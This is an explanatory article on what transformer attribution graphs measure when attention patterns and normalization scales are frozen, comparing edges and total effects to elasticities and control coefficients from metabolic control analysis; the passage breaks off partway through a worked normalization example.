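# What attribution graphs of transformers can and cannot show when normalization and attention are held fixed

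## What is an attribution graph, and why must the network be made linear to draw one?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model computed one particular output. Its nodes stand for the pieces of text in the prompt, the internal features active while the model processed it, and the candidates for the next piece of text. Each edge is labeled with the amount by which one node directly raised or lowered another. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to break trained neural networks into components people can understand. Most current work follows *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic.

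The numbers on the edges are exact only for a simplified copy of the model on a single prompt. A transformer recomputes its attention patterns and normalization scales for every input, but the copy fixes both at the values they took on that prompt. Researchers call these values frozen, meaning that they don't respond to changes elsewhere in the network or pass them on.

### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which are the model's probabilities for the next token.

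A transformer turns tokens into logits through a stack of layers, which interpretability researchers usually describe in the terms that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out. At every token position, the model maintains a vector called the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and each layer adds its output to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final residual stream into logits.

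Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. The attention block consists of several heads running in parallel. For position *i* a head computes a query vector, and for each position *j* up to and including *i* a key vector, in both cases by multiplying the residual stream by a learned matrix. The dot product of query and key is the attention score. A softmax over the scores yields the attention pattern, a set of weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then adds

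$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

to the residual stream at position *i*, where $x_j$ is the vector at position *j* and $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix. Elhage and colleagues split the head along this line: its QK circuit (query and key) sets where the head attends, and its OV circuit (output and value) sets what it copies from there. For a given pattern the head's output is linear in the residual stream. The pattern itself is far from linear, since each score already multiplies one residual stream vector by another before the softmax is applied.

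The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (its neurons), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to produce a vector the size of the residual stream.

Before each of the two blocks, the model divides the residual stream vector by its normalization scale, a number proportional to the vector's length. This is RMSNorm; the older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries. Both then apply learned constants, which don't cause a problem for linearity. The division makes this step nonlinear because the divisor depends on everything written to the residual stream so far.

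### Why attribution needs a sum

Attributing an output means splitting it among its causes. The split is obvious when the output is a sum. If *y* = 3*a* + 2*b*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, then *a* contributed 6 and *b* contributed 2, which together account for all 8.

A product can't be split this way. Let *y* = *ab*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, so *y* = 6. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole 6. Multiplying each factor by the derivative of *y* with respect to it, a common attribution method, also credits 6 to each, so the shares add up to 12. One can invent a rule for dividing the 6, but the equation doesn't determine which rule to use.

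Transformers contain many such products. A head's output is an attention weight times a copied vector, and earlier layers influence both factors. Normalization is a quotient with the same difficulty. Freezing resolves it by treating one factor as a constant. If *a* is fixed at 2, then *y* = 2*b* and *b* contributed all 6. The attribution is now exact, but it gives no credit to whatever upstream caused *a* to be 2, and every edge in an attribution graph has this limitation.

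### Features in place of neurons

MLPs need different treatment because freezing them would leave nothing to explain. Their neurons also make poor nodes because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a sparse dictionary, which is a much larger set of features. Only a few of these features are active on any given input, and many have a recognizable meaning.

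The dictionary that suits circuit work is the transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to explore in depth. A transcoder is a wide, sparse substitute for one MLP. It receives the MLP's input *x*, computes feature activations

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}),$$

and outputs $W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$, which training pushes toward the real MLP's output while a penalty keeps most of *z* at zero. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Every feature thus owns an encoder vector, which determines how strongly a given input activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

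The older sparse autoencoder only rewrites a vector in terms of features, so a path from one autoencoder feature to a later one still runs through the MLP's neurons, and its strength changes with the input. A transcoder replaces the MLP. The contribution of one transcoder feature to a later one at the same token position, through the residual stream, is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. That dot product is the same on every prompt. Transcoder features also seem no harder to interpret than autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

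### Building the local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues use a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstruction of an MLP's output therefore sums contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

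Swapping these features in for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. Nothing is frozen yet, including attention. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would presumably be higher on easier cases. The average normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with 88 features active per token, and 21.7% for Haiku, with 235. Open dictionaries are not obviously better. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), who present *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, report that theirs explain roughly 70 to 80% of the variance on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Reconstruction errors compound because each layer works on the output of the ones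 before.

A model that matches the original model's output half the time is an unreliable basis for explaining any particular output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt and call the result the local replacement model.

Researchers run the original model on the prompt and record, for every layer and position, the difference between the true MLP output and the features' reconstruction of it. They add these differences back as constant vectors, called error terms. They also fix the attention patterns from this run, so that each head copies from the same positions with the same weights even if its inputs change. They fix the normalization scales too, so that each normalization step divides by a recorded constant. The OV circuits still operate, so information still flows between positions along the routes that the heads took on that prompt.

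The local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss and the frozen numbers are the ones the original computed. A dictionary with no features would pass the same check, since the error terms would then contain the entire output of every MLP. Exact agreement on the prompt is therefore no evidence that the two networks work in the same way, as Ameisen and colleagues say explicitly. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. The property that matters is mechanistic faithfulness, their term for how closely the replacement's responses to perturbations match the original's. Measuring it requires perturbing both networks.

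One of the paper's examples shows how the mechanisms can differ. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary per-layer transcoders contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this path into features at layer 1 that write directly to all the later layers. The resulting graph is much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, and if the original model does that too, the cross-layer graph omits part of the mechanism even though every logit is still correct.

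### What an edge measures

The graph has nodes for token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. Error nodes have outgoing edges only; nothing in the graph explains where they come from. The weight of an edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight, the amount by which the target's input rises per unit of source activation. To get the virtual weight one differentiates through the network with stop-gradients, which are instructions to the software to treat a quantity as a constant when it takes derivatives. They apply to the attention patterns, the normalization scales and the MLP outputs. With $d_s^{\,\ell}$ for the source's decoder vector at layer $\ell$ and $e_t$ for the target's encoder vector,

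$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top} J_{\ell}\, d_s^{\,\ell}.$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of source and target. $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that maps a small change in the residual stream at the source's position after layer $\ell$ to the resulting change at the target's position and layer. With everything nonlinear frozen, this matrix is a sum over routes:

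$$J_\ell = \sum_{\text{paths } p}\ \prod_{i \in p} \pi_i.$$

Every path takes one step per layer. When a step stays on the residual stream, $\pi_i$ is the identity. When it goes through an attention head to another position, $\pi_i$ is that head's OV matrix times its frozen attention weight. The frozen normalization scales are constants that divide the input to each head or feature that reads from the residual stream.

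Suppose a source feature has activation 4, the target sits at a later position, and two heads connect them, with attention weights 0.5 and 0.25. Per unit of source activation, the first head's OV circuit contributes 0.6 along the target's encoder vector, and the second's contributes −0.4. The edge is 4 × (0.5 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.8. If the second head had attended twice as strongly, the edge would be 0.4. The graph treats the attention weights as fixed, so if some other feature caused the second head to attend weakly, and so doubled the edge, the graph would not show that effect.

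A single backward pass gives the weights of all edges into a target, so the paths don't have to be listed one by one. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) start this pass by placing the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads the residual stream. If the target is a logit, they instead use its unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector. When they kept only the 7,500 most influential features, each graph took between a few seconds and a minute or two to compute on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

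Since everything between features is now linear, the edges into a feature add up to its preactivation, the input to its activation function. That function is the only nonlinearity left. In the cross-layer transcoder it is a JumpReLU, which passes the preactivation through unchanged above a learned threshold and outputs zero below it. The local replacement model is therefore piecewise linear. Effects add as long as the same features stay active, but a change large enough to push a feature across its threshold moves the network into a different linear region, with a different graph.

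Each edge also represents only a direct effect. The stop-gradients keep the calculation from passing through intermediate features, so if *s* influences *t* through a third feature, the graph shows two edges in a row. Researchers must choose how to combine such chains into an overall influence score and how to prune what scores low. Some pruning is unavoidable, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

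### An acronym, traced

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with a prompt about a fictional organization, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completed with "DAG".

The graph for this output has three main paths, one for each word whose initial was still missing. Features active on "Digital" feed features that promote an acronym with D in the right place, and features active on "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. These paths converge on features that promote "DA" and then "DAG", which raise the logit of the final token. Attention connects each word to its letter. For example, OV circuits carry information from the position of "Digital" to the end of the prompt, where MLP features amplify it. Each group of word features also has a direct edge to the logit, which represents the part of its effect that no later MLP feature mediates. Other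 features, which respond to being inside an acronym or to the N already in the prompt, also raise the logit.

The researchers grouped features by hand to make the boxes in the published diagram. For instance, three features each respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so they merged the three features into one "supernode".

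In the graph, "National" has almost no influence on the output, although a reader would say that it explains why the acronym starts with N and why the next letter has to come from "Digital". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by influencing where heads attend, which the graph doesn't show because the attention patterns are frozen. Their follow-up experiments can't confirm this either, because they kept the patterns frozen while suppressing groups of features and measuring how others responded. The omission is small and easy to spot in this example, but on prompts that depend mostly on choosing the right place to attend, such as multiple-choice questions, the graph can leave out most of the explanation.

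### From thought experiment to standard tooling

Freezing attention predates attribution graphs. Elhage and colleagues presented it in 2021 as a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record its attention patterns, then again with those patterns fixed. In the models they studied, which had no MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. They set layer normalization aside, arguing that it can be merged into neighboring weights "up to a variable scaling", which later methods freeze. They could not treat MLPs the same way because of the nonlinear function in the middle of each one.

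Transcoders removed that obstacle. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues used them while treating the attention weights as fixed, and followed contributions through the OV circuits only. They called this standard practice and credited Elhage and colleagues. They conceded that it hides how features help determine where heads attend, but argued that knowing what a head copies is valuable enough on its own. For LayerNorm, they multiplied by a constant estimated from the ratio of the vector's length before and after normalization, citing earlier work, some of it their own, that suggests this approximation is reasonable. Ameisen and colleagues describe the core of their own method as essentially the same, extended to cross-layer transcoders and with error nodes added.

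Freezing attention patterns and normalization denominators remains the usual way to build a graph. Anthropic backed an open-source library, circuit-tracer, developed by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, which *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) calls the reference implementation. Hanna and Ameisen used it in 2026 on five Qwen-3 models, detaching both quantities from the computation. They state that the edge values are exact given those quantities but don't count contributions to the quantities themselves. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, froze the same quantities in Gemma-3-4B, a model that takes images as well as text. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) also froze them. Draye and colleagues list frozen attention first among the limitations of their library and name attribution for attention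 as the next thing to add.

One public exception is Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate and browse attribution graphs. It now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which attention has its own nodes, and it lists the features that contributed most to a node's attention from one position to another.

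## What does metabolic control analysis say about a linearized network, and how much carries over to a transformer?

Biochemists faced a similar difficulty in studying cells. Enzymes speed up a cell's chemical reactions, which affect one another through the substances they produce and consume. A researcher can purify one enzyme, fix the concentrations around it and measure how it responds. But in a living cell, those concentrations shift as soon as the enzyme's activity changes, so the researcher can't tell from this measurement how much the enzyme matters there. Metabolic control analysis linearizes the network around one state, as an attribution graph does, but it has separate terms for how one part responds in isolation and how the whole system responds. It also relates the two.

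Nobody appears to have applied metabolic control analysis to attribution graphs in published work. The biochemistry is well established, but its implications for transformers are argued from the definitions in the two fields, and no experiment has tested them.

### The search for the rate-limiting step

Biochemists long assumed that one slow reaction, the rate-limiting step, set the speed of a whole metabolic pathway. They looked for it mostly by examining enzymes one at a time. *Metabolic Regulation and Mathematical Models* (Heinrich, Rapoport and Rapoport, 1977) reviewed their criteria and gave counterexamples. One criterion was a low maximum speed, but in glycolysis, the pathway that breaks down glucose, the enzymes aldolase and enolase have rather low maximum speeds and don't regulate the pathway. Pyruvate kinase has a high maximum speed, yet it influences the concentrations of many substances.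 Another approach was to look for molecules that activate or inhibit a purified enzyme, but many enzymes that respond to such molecules have no regulatory role in the cell.

Two groups independently developed a replacement for the idea of a single limiting step. Henrik Kacser and J. A. Burns published theirs in 1973, and Heinrich and Rapoport published a similar one in *A Linear Steady-State Treatment of Enzymatic Chains* (1974). Both groups asked how much the flow through a pathway changes when one enzyme becomes slightly more active. The answer is a number rather than a yes or no, so several enzymes can share control. *Control analysis in the identification of key enzymes driving metabolic adaptations* (de Atauri, Foguet and Cascante, 2023) credits the two papers with overturning the dogma of a single limiting step.

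### Responses in isolation and in the system

The theory describes a pathway by the concentrations of its substances, *S*, and the rates of its reactions, *v*. Each concentration rises with the reactions that produce the substance and falls with those that consume it:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = N\,v(S, p).$$

The matrix *N* records how many molecules of each substance each reaction makes or uses up. The vector *p* contains the parameters set outside the pathway, such as the amount of each enzyme. At a steady state the right-hand side is zero, so the concentrations stay constant while material keeps flowing through the pathway. The rate of each reaction at steady state is its flux, *J*.

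An elasticity is the relative response of one reaction's rate to one substance while everything else stays fixed:

$$\varepsilon^{i}_{S} = \frac{S}{v_i}\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial S}.$$

If the elasticity is 0.5, 1% more of the substance makes the reaction 0.5% faster. *A Simple Comparison of Biochemical Systems Theory and Metabolic Control Analysis* (Sauro, 2024) explains that the term comes from economics, where elasticities describe supply and demand. An elasticity is a property of a single reaction. Experimenters can measure it directly without knowing the reaction's full rate law, according to *Putting the "Control" in Metabolic Control Analysis* (Rao, Sauro and Arkin, 2004).

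A control coefficient is the relative response of the whole system to a small relative change in one step. For enzymes whose reaction rate is proportional to their amount *e*, the coefficients for a flux and for a concentration are

$$C^{J}_{i} = \frac{e_i}{J}\,\frac{dJ}{de_i}, \qquad C^{S}_{i} = \frac{e_i}{S}\,\frac{dS}{de_i}.$$

Control coefficients compare two steady states. The experimenter changes an enzyme a little, waits for every concentration to settle, and measures again. De Atauri and colleagues write control coefficients with total derivatives to distinguish them from elasticities, which they write with partial derivatives. They also use separate symbols for a reaction's rate *v* and its flux *J*, although the two are equal at steady state, because *v* stands for the enzyme's activity considered independently of the system and *J* for a property of the system.

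Two pairs of theorems constrain the coefficients. The summation theorem holds that the control coefficients of all the steps add up to one for a flux and to zero for a concentration:

$$\sum_i C^{J}_{i} = 1, \qquad \sum_i C^{S}_{i} = 0.$$

The reason is that increasing every enzyme by the same percentage speeds up the whole pathway by that percentage and leaves the concentrations alone. The connectivity theorem relates control to elasticity. For any one substance *S*,

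$$\sum_i C^{J}_{i}\,\varepsilon^{i}_{S} = 0, \qquad \sum_i C^{S}_{i}\,\varepsilon^{i}_{S} = -1.$$

The last sum is zero if the concentration coefficients refer to a different substance from the elasticities. The founders derived these rules from thought experiments, and mathematical proofs came later. Liu (2025) proves both theorems with a few lines of calculus in *Simple Proofs of the Summation and Connectivity Theorems in Metabolic Control Analysis*.

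The theorems make it possible to calculate control coefficients from elasticities. Hofmeyr, in *Metabolic control analysis in a nutshell* (2001), derives the general formula by differentiating the steady-state equation. If no combination of substances has a fixed total, it reads

$$C^{S} = -(N\varepsilon)^{-1}N, \qquad C^{J} = I + \varepsilon\,C^{S}.$$

The symbols now stand for matrices of coefficients, in absolute rather than percentage terms, though Hofmeyr shows that the equations keep the same form for percentages after rescaling. The right-hand sides contain only the reaction scheme *N* and elasticities. A biochemist who has measured every enzyme's local responses can therefore compute how the whole pathway will respond to small changes.

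In the equation for $C^J$, the identity matrix *I* represents each enzyme changing the rate of its own reaction and no other, which is what happens if all the concentrations stay fixed. The term $\varepsilon\,C^S$ adds the effects of changes in the concentrations. Liu makes the same split in his proof and notes that *S* counts as an independent variable in the direct term.

### A pathway with two enzymes

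A small example makes the difference concrete. Suppose that a supply at a fixed concentration of 10 feeds a substance *S*, which a second reaction then consumes:

$$v_1 = e_1(10 - S), \qquad v_2 = e_2 S.$$

The first reaction slows as *S* accumulates, and the second speeds up. With $e_1 = 4$ and $e_2 = 1$, the rates are equal when 4(10 − *S*) = *S*, so *S* = 8 and the flux is also 8.

For arbitrary enzyme amounts the same calculation gives

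$$S = \frac{10\,e_1}{e_1 + e_2}, \qquad J = \frac{10\,e_1 e_2}{e_1 + e_2}.$$

Differentiating these gives flux control coefficients of $e_2/(e_1+e_2) = 0.2$ for the first enzyme and $e_1/(e_1+e_2) = 0.8$ for the second. The concentration control coefficients are 0.2 and −0.2. Since *S* and both rates equal 8, the elasticities equal the slopes of the rate equations, −4 and 1.

These values satisfy both theorems. For summation, the flux coefficients add up to 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and the concentration coefficients to 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. For connectivity, the flux coefficients weighted by the elasticities add up to 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 1 = 0, and the concentration coefficients weighted the same way add up to 0.2 × (−4) + (−0.2) × 1 = −1.

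Hofmeyr's formula gives the same coefficients from the elasticities alone. Here *N* is the row (1, −1), because the first reaction makes *S* and the second uses it. Then $N\varepsilon = -4 - 1 = -5$, and $C^S = (0.2, -0.2)$. The flux coefficients are

$$C^{J} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-4\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2 & -0.2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.8\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

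The rows stand for the two reactions and the columns for the two enzymes. The rows are identical because both reactions must run at the same rate in a steady state.

The reaction that responds more strongly to *S* has the enzyme with less control. If the first enzyme increases by 1%, *S* rises by about 0.2%. With an elasticity of −4, this slows the first reaction by about 0.8%, leaving a net increase of about 0.2%. The second reaction is less sensitive to *S*, so the change in *S* offsets less of the effect of increasing its enzyme.

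More complicated pathways don't follow the simple rule that high elasticity means low control. Heinrich and colleagues analyze a substrate cycle, in which one enzyme makes a substance, a second converts it back, and a third lets some of it leave the cycle. Suppose the forward reaction runs at 10 and the backward reaction at 9, so the outflow is 1. If neither cycle reaction responds to the substance between them, a 1% increase in the forward enzyme raises the outflow by 0.1, or 10%, so its control coefficient is 10. The backward enzyme's coefficient is −9, even though its elasticity is zero. The outflow reaction responds to the substance, but its enzyme has no control over the outflow. The summation theorem still holds, since 10 − 9 + 0 = 1.

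An elasticity therefore describes a reaction accurately but is a poor guide to how much the reaction's enzyme matters to the pathway. Likewise, a drug or other outside influence can strongly affect an enzyme but may have little effect on the pathway. Heinrich and colleagues state that a molecule can regulate a pathway through an enzyme only if it affects the enzyme strongly and the enzyme has control over the pathway. In modern terms, the system's response is the product of an elasticity and a control coefficient.

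### Clamping the shared substance

Now suppose an experimenter holds *S* at 8, adding or removing it as needed, and then doubles the second enzyme. The second reaction runs at 2 × 8 = 16. The first still runs at 8, because neither its enzyme nor *S* has changed. The pathway now consumes *S* twice as fast as it produces it, so it is no longer in a steady state. If the experimenter stopped adding *S*, its concentration would fall, slowing the second reaction and speeding up the first until both ran at about 13.3.

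| Change | First and second rates with *S* clamped at 8 | *S* when free | Flux when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 and 8 | 8 | 8 |
| First enzyme doubled | 16 and 8 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Second enzyme doubled | 8 and 16 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Both doubled | 16 and 16 | 8 | 16 |

With *S* clamped, the two enzymes look equally important, since doubling either one doubles the rate of its own reaction and doesn't affect the other reaction. With *S* free to change, doubling the first enzyme raises the flux by 11% and doubling the second raises it by 67%. The clamped experiment can't reveal this difference, however precise it is, because the difference depends entirely on how *S* changes.

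The clamped and free results agree when both enzymes double, because *S* then does not change. More generally, the correction term $\varepsilon\,C^S$ is the product of how strongly the reactions respond to the shared substance and how far a change moves that substance. When there is only one such substance, clamping introduces no error if either factor is zero, and the clamped result is misleading only if both are appreciable.

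We can also clamp *S* for only one reaction. If the first reaction behaves as if *S* were always 8, then $v_1 = 2e_1$, while the second still responds to the real *S*. At the original enzyme amounts, both rates and *S* are still 8. But removing the first reaction's response to *S* changes the apparent flux control coefficients of both enzymes, to 1 for the first and 0 for the second, where the true values are 0.2 and 0.8.

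The error in predicting *S* is just as large. Sauro derives a formula for how *S* responds to the supply in a two-step pathway. The response is the first reaction's elasticity to the supply, divided by the second reaction's elasticity to *S* minus the first's. Here the elasticity to the supply is 5, so the response is 5/(1 + 4) = 1, and raising the supply by 1% raises *S* by 1%. In the half-clamped version the first reaction no longer responds to *S*, so the formula gives 5/1 = 5.

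Models of real pathways can also have the same steady state but different distributions of control. De Atauri and colleagues built variants of a model of the first steps of glycolysis in mouse muscle. The variants differed in which substance, if any, inhibits the first enzyme, hexokinase. They adjusted the variants to have the same fluxes and concentrations, then compared how control was distributed. They conclude that kinetic properties, including feedback, can produce distributions that nobody could predict from the reaction scheme alone.

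### Edges as elasticities

An edge in an attribution graph corresponds to an elasticity. If the source's activation rises by 1%, the target's input rises by 1% of the edge weight, as long as normalization and attention stay frozen. Dividing the edge weight by the target's total input gives the elasticity as biochemists define it. For example, an edge weight of 0.8 and a total input of 2 give an elasticity of 0.4. Like an enzyme's elasticity, this number can be accurate without showing how much the source matters to the output.

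A control coefficient corresponds to a total effect, the change in the output when a researcher alters one feature slightly and lets the original model recompute everything downstream, including attention patterns and normalization scales. These patterns and scales are like the substance *S* in that many components influence them, many others depend on them, and the graph holds them fixed. Hofmeyr treats any concentration that something external keeps constant as a parameter rather than a variable, and freezing a normalization scale likewise makes it a parameter.

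| In metabolic control analysis | In a transformer | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Steady state of a pathway | Activations on one prompt | The activations aren't an equilibrium |
| Clamped concentration | Frozen normalization scale or attention pattern | The transformer has one scale per normalization step and position, and one pattern per head and position |
| Elasticity | Edge weight divided by the target's total input | Edges come from features, error terms and tokens, not substances |
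| Amount of an enzyme | Multiplier on a feature's activation | The researcher has to add the multiplier |
| Control coefficient | Total effect of a small change in a feature | Logits have no natural zero for measuring percentages |
| Matrix inversion | Sum of effects along all paths in the graph | The sum is finite because the graph has no loops |

An attribution graph resembles the half-clamped pathway more than the fully clamped one, because effects can still pass from feature to feature along chains of edges. Let *W* be the matrix of direct effects per unit of change, in the region where the same features stay active. The combined effect along paths of every length, counting each node's effect on itself as one, is then

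$$I + W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots = (I - W)^{-1}.$$

This calculation does for the graph what Hofmeyr's inversion does for a pathway, and it is exact for the local replacement model. But *W* has no entries for effects that go through a normalization scale or an attention pattern. In the half-clamped pathway, leaving out one such response assigned all the control to the wrong enzyme. Adding up every path in a graph can't recover the missing effects, and the calculation wouldn't reveal that they were left out.

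The analogy also suggests how to detect the problem. In the clamped experiment, the two reactions run at different rates, so a biochemist can see that the pathway has left its steady state. Similarly, when a researcher perturbs the local replacement model, the residual stream changes, but the frozen scale and attention patterns still correspond to the old one. The original model could never be in this condition. Recomputing both from the perturbed residual stream would show how large the mismatch is, though even a large mismatch may not matter for a target that barely depends on the quantity that changed.

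Experiments can also hold some variables fixed and let others respond. The suppression experiments by Ameisen and colleagues let later features respond but held attention fixed, so they measured something between an elasticity and a control coefficient.

Unlike the concentration of *S*, an attention weight can't change on its own, because the softmax makes the weights in a pattern add up to one. Some substances in metabolic networks are subject to a similar constraint. Hofmeyr works through a pathway in which one reaction converts a substance into another and a second reaction converts it back, so the sum of their concentrations never changes. He treats one of the pair as dependent on the other and adds a matrix to the equations to account for the constraint. For attention, the whole pattern, or the scores that determine it, is a better counterpart of *S* than a single weight.

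Both methods also describe only one state. Rao and colleagues illustrate this with a model of how bacteria make the amino acid tryptophan. When tryptophan is plentiful, two feedback loops reduce the activity of the genes involved, and the balance between the loops probably depends on the tryptophan concentration. But the loops look equivalent in equations linearized around a single steady state. Similarly, if two attention heads do the same thing on one prompt but respond differently to a change in wording, an attribution graph for that prompt won't show the difference.

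### Where the comparison fails

A forward pass through a transformer has no feedback, because later layers can't alter what earlier layers computed. In the two-enzyme pathway, *S* affects the reaction that produces it, which is why the first enzyme has so little control. The distinction between clamped and free variables still applies without feedback, because it only requires an effect to pass through the clamped variable. For example, a feature can change a normalization scale, and the scale can change the input to a later feature. But there's no reason to expect effects through a frozen variable to oppose every change, as those through *S* do. They might reinforce the direct effect, cancel it or reverse it.

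The mathematics is also simpler without loops, because the sum over paths in a graph ends at the longest path and so the inverse always exists. In a reaction network, the inverse may not exist. Hofmeyr states that a steady state requires the matrix $N\varepsilon$ to be invertible. The state is also stable, meaning that the network returns to it after a small disturbance, if the eigenvalues of the matrix have negative real parts. In the example the matrix is the single number −5, so the pathway is stable. Heinrich and colleagues consider only stable steady states because they think no others can be physiologically relevant. Transformers don't raise the question of stability, because they compute one definite set of activations for each input.

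A transformer also doesn't take time to settle. After doubling an enzyme, a biochemist has to wait while concentrations drift toward new values, whereas a researcher who changes a feature only has to compute the rest of the forward pass. The word "steady" therefore doesn't fit a transformer, but we can still define a total effect. Even biochemists don't need a steady state for this. *Control coefficients and rate-limiting steps*, a tutorial page from DBK Group, extends control coefficients to systems that settle into other kinds of long-term behavior.

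A more awkward difference is that enzyme amounts are parameters, while feature activations are variables. Something outside the pathway sets the amount of an enzyme, but the transformer itself computes each feature's activation from earlier ones. Asking what happens if a feature is 1% stronger is therefore ambiguous, because the feature can become stronger through an upstream change, which will usually affect other features too, or through a direct intervention. One remedy is to multiply each feature's activation by a number that is normally 1 and measure how the output responds to small changes in that number. The multiplier then corresponds to the amount of enzyme. However, it doesn't represent anything in the original model, and the choice of features determines which multipliers exist, so two dictionaries trained on the same model would give different lists of steps over which to distribute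 control.

Percentage changes are also harder to define at the output. The fluxes in the example are positive, so their relative changes are well defined, but a logit can be negative or zero. Adding the same constant to every logit also alters every percentage change while leaving the model's probabilities the same. Using absolute changes in the difference between two logits avoids these problems, but the theorems as stated do not apply to a control coefficient defined that way. The summation theorem relies on the flux scaling by the same factor as the enzymes when all of them are scaled together, and the definition of an attribution graph does not guarantee that a logit scales this way with the features.

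Finally, control coefficients describe the effects of very small changes, while interpretability researchers often ablate a component, which means removing it entirely. In the two-enzyme pathway, nothing makes *S* without the first enzyme and nothing consumes it without the second, so ablating either one reduces the flux from 8 to 0. By this measure, the enzymes are equally important, although one has four times as much control over the flux as the other.

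## What is lost when normalization scales are held fixed?

Attribution graphs hold normalization scales and attention fixed, and the scales are the simpler of the two. A normalization scale depends only on the length of the residual stream vector, so we can write down exactly what fixing it removes. Researchers have also measured the size of this loss in several models.

### The missing term

Let *x* be the residual stream vector at one position and *s* its normalization scale. A feature or logit with vector *e* receives the dot product of *e* with the normalized vector *x*/*s*. This number, $y = e \cdot x / s$, is called its reading.

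Suppose that a component adds a small vector *w* to the residual stream. With *s* frozen, the reading changes by $e \cdot w / s$, which is what an edge in the graph measures. But the real scale is proportional to the length of *x*, so it changes too. The quotient rule gives the true derivative of the normalized vector:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right) = \frac{1}{s}I - \frac{x}{s^2}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{s}\left(I - \hat{x}\hat{x}^{\top}\right).$$

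Here $\hat{x}$ is the unit vector in the direction of *x*. The frozen derivative is $\frac{1}{s}I$, without the second term. The matrix $\hat{x}\hat{x}^{\top}$ picks out the part of a change that lies along *x*. A change along *x* alone lengthens or shortens the residual stream without turning it. Normalization cancels this change completely, but in the frozen version it has its full effect. LayerNorm has the same derivative once the mean has been subtracted from the vector's entries.

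For the reading, this means

$$\Delta y \approx \frac{e \cdot w}{s} - y\,\frac{\hat{x} \cdot w}{|x|}.$$

The fraction in the second term is the relative increase in the length of the residual stream. If a component makes the stream 1% longer, every reading at that position shrinks by 1%, whatever the feature or logit responds to. The graph omits the second term, which is the counterpart of the correction $\varepsilon\,C^S$ in metabolic control analysis, with the scale as the shared quantity.

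Both terms are proportional to *w*, so the percentage error doesn't shrink when the component is small. Splitting an attention head or an MLP into thousands of features doesn't help either, since each feature's edge can be wrong by as large a fraction as before. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a first-order Taylor approximation, but a Taylor approximation has the right value and slope at the original point, while a model with frozen scales has only the right value. They suspect that the missing denominators explain why perturbations in the local replacement model often have effects of the wrong size.

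### A vector with two components

Dividing *x* = (3, 4) by its length, 5, and reading out the first coordinate gives 3/5 = 0.6. Suppose one component of the model wrote the 3 and another wrote the 4.

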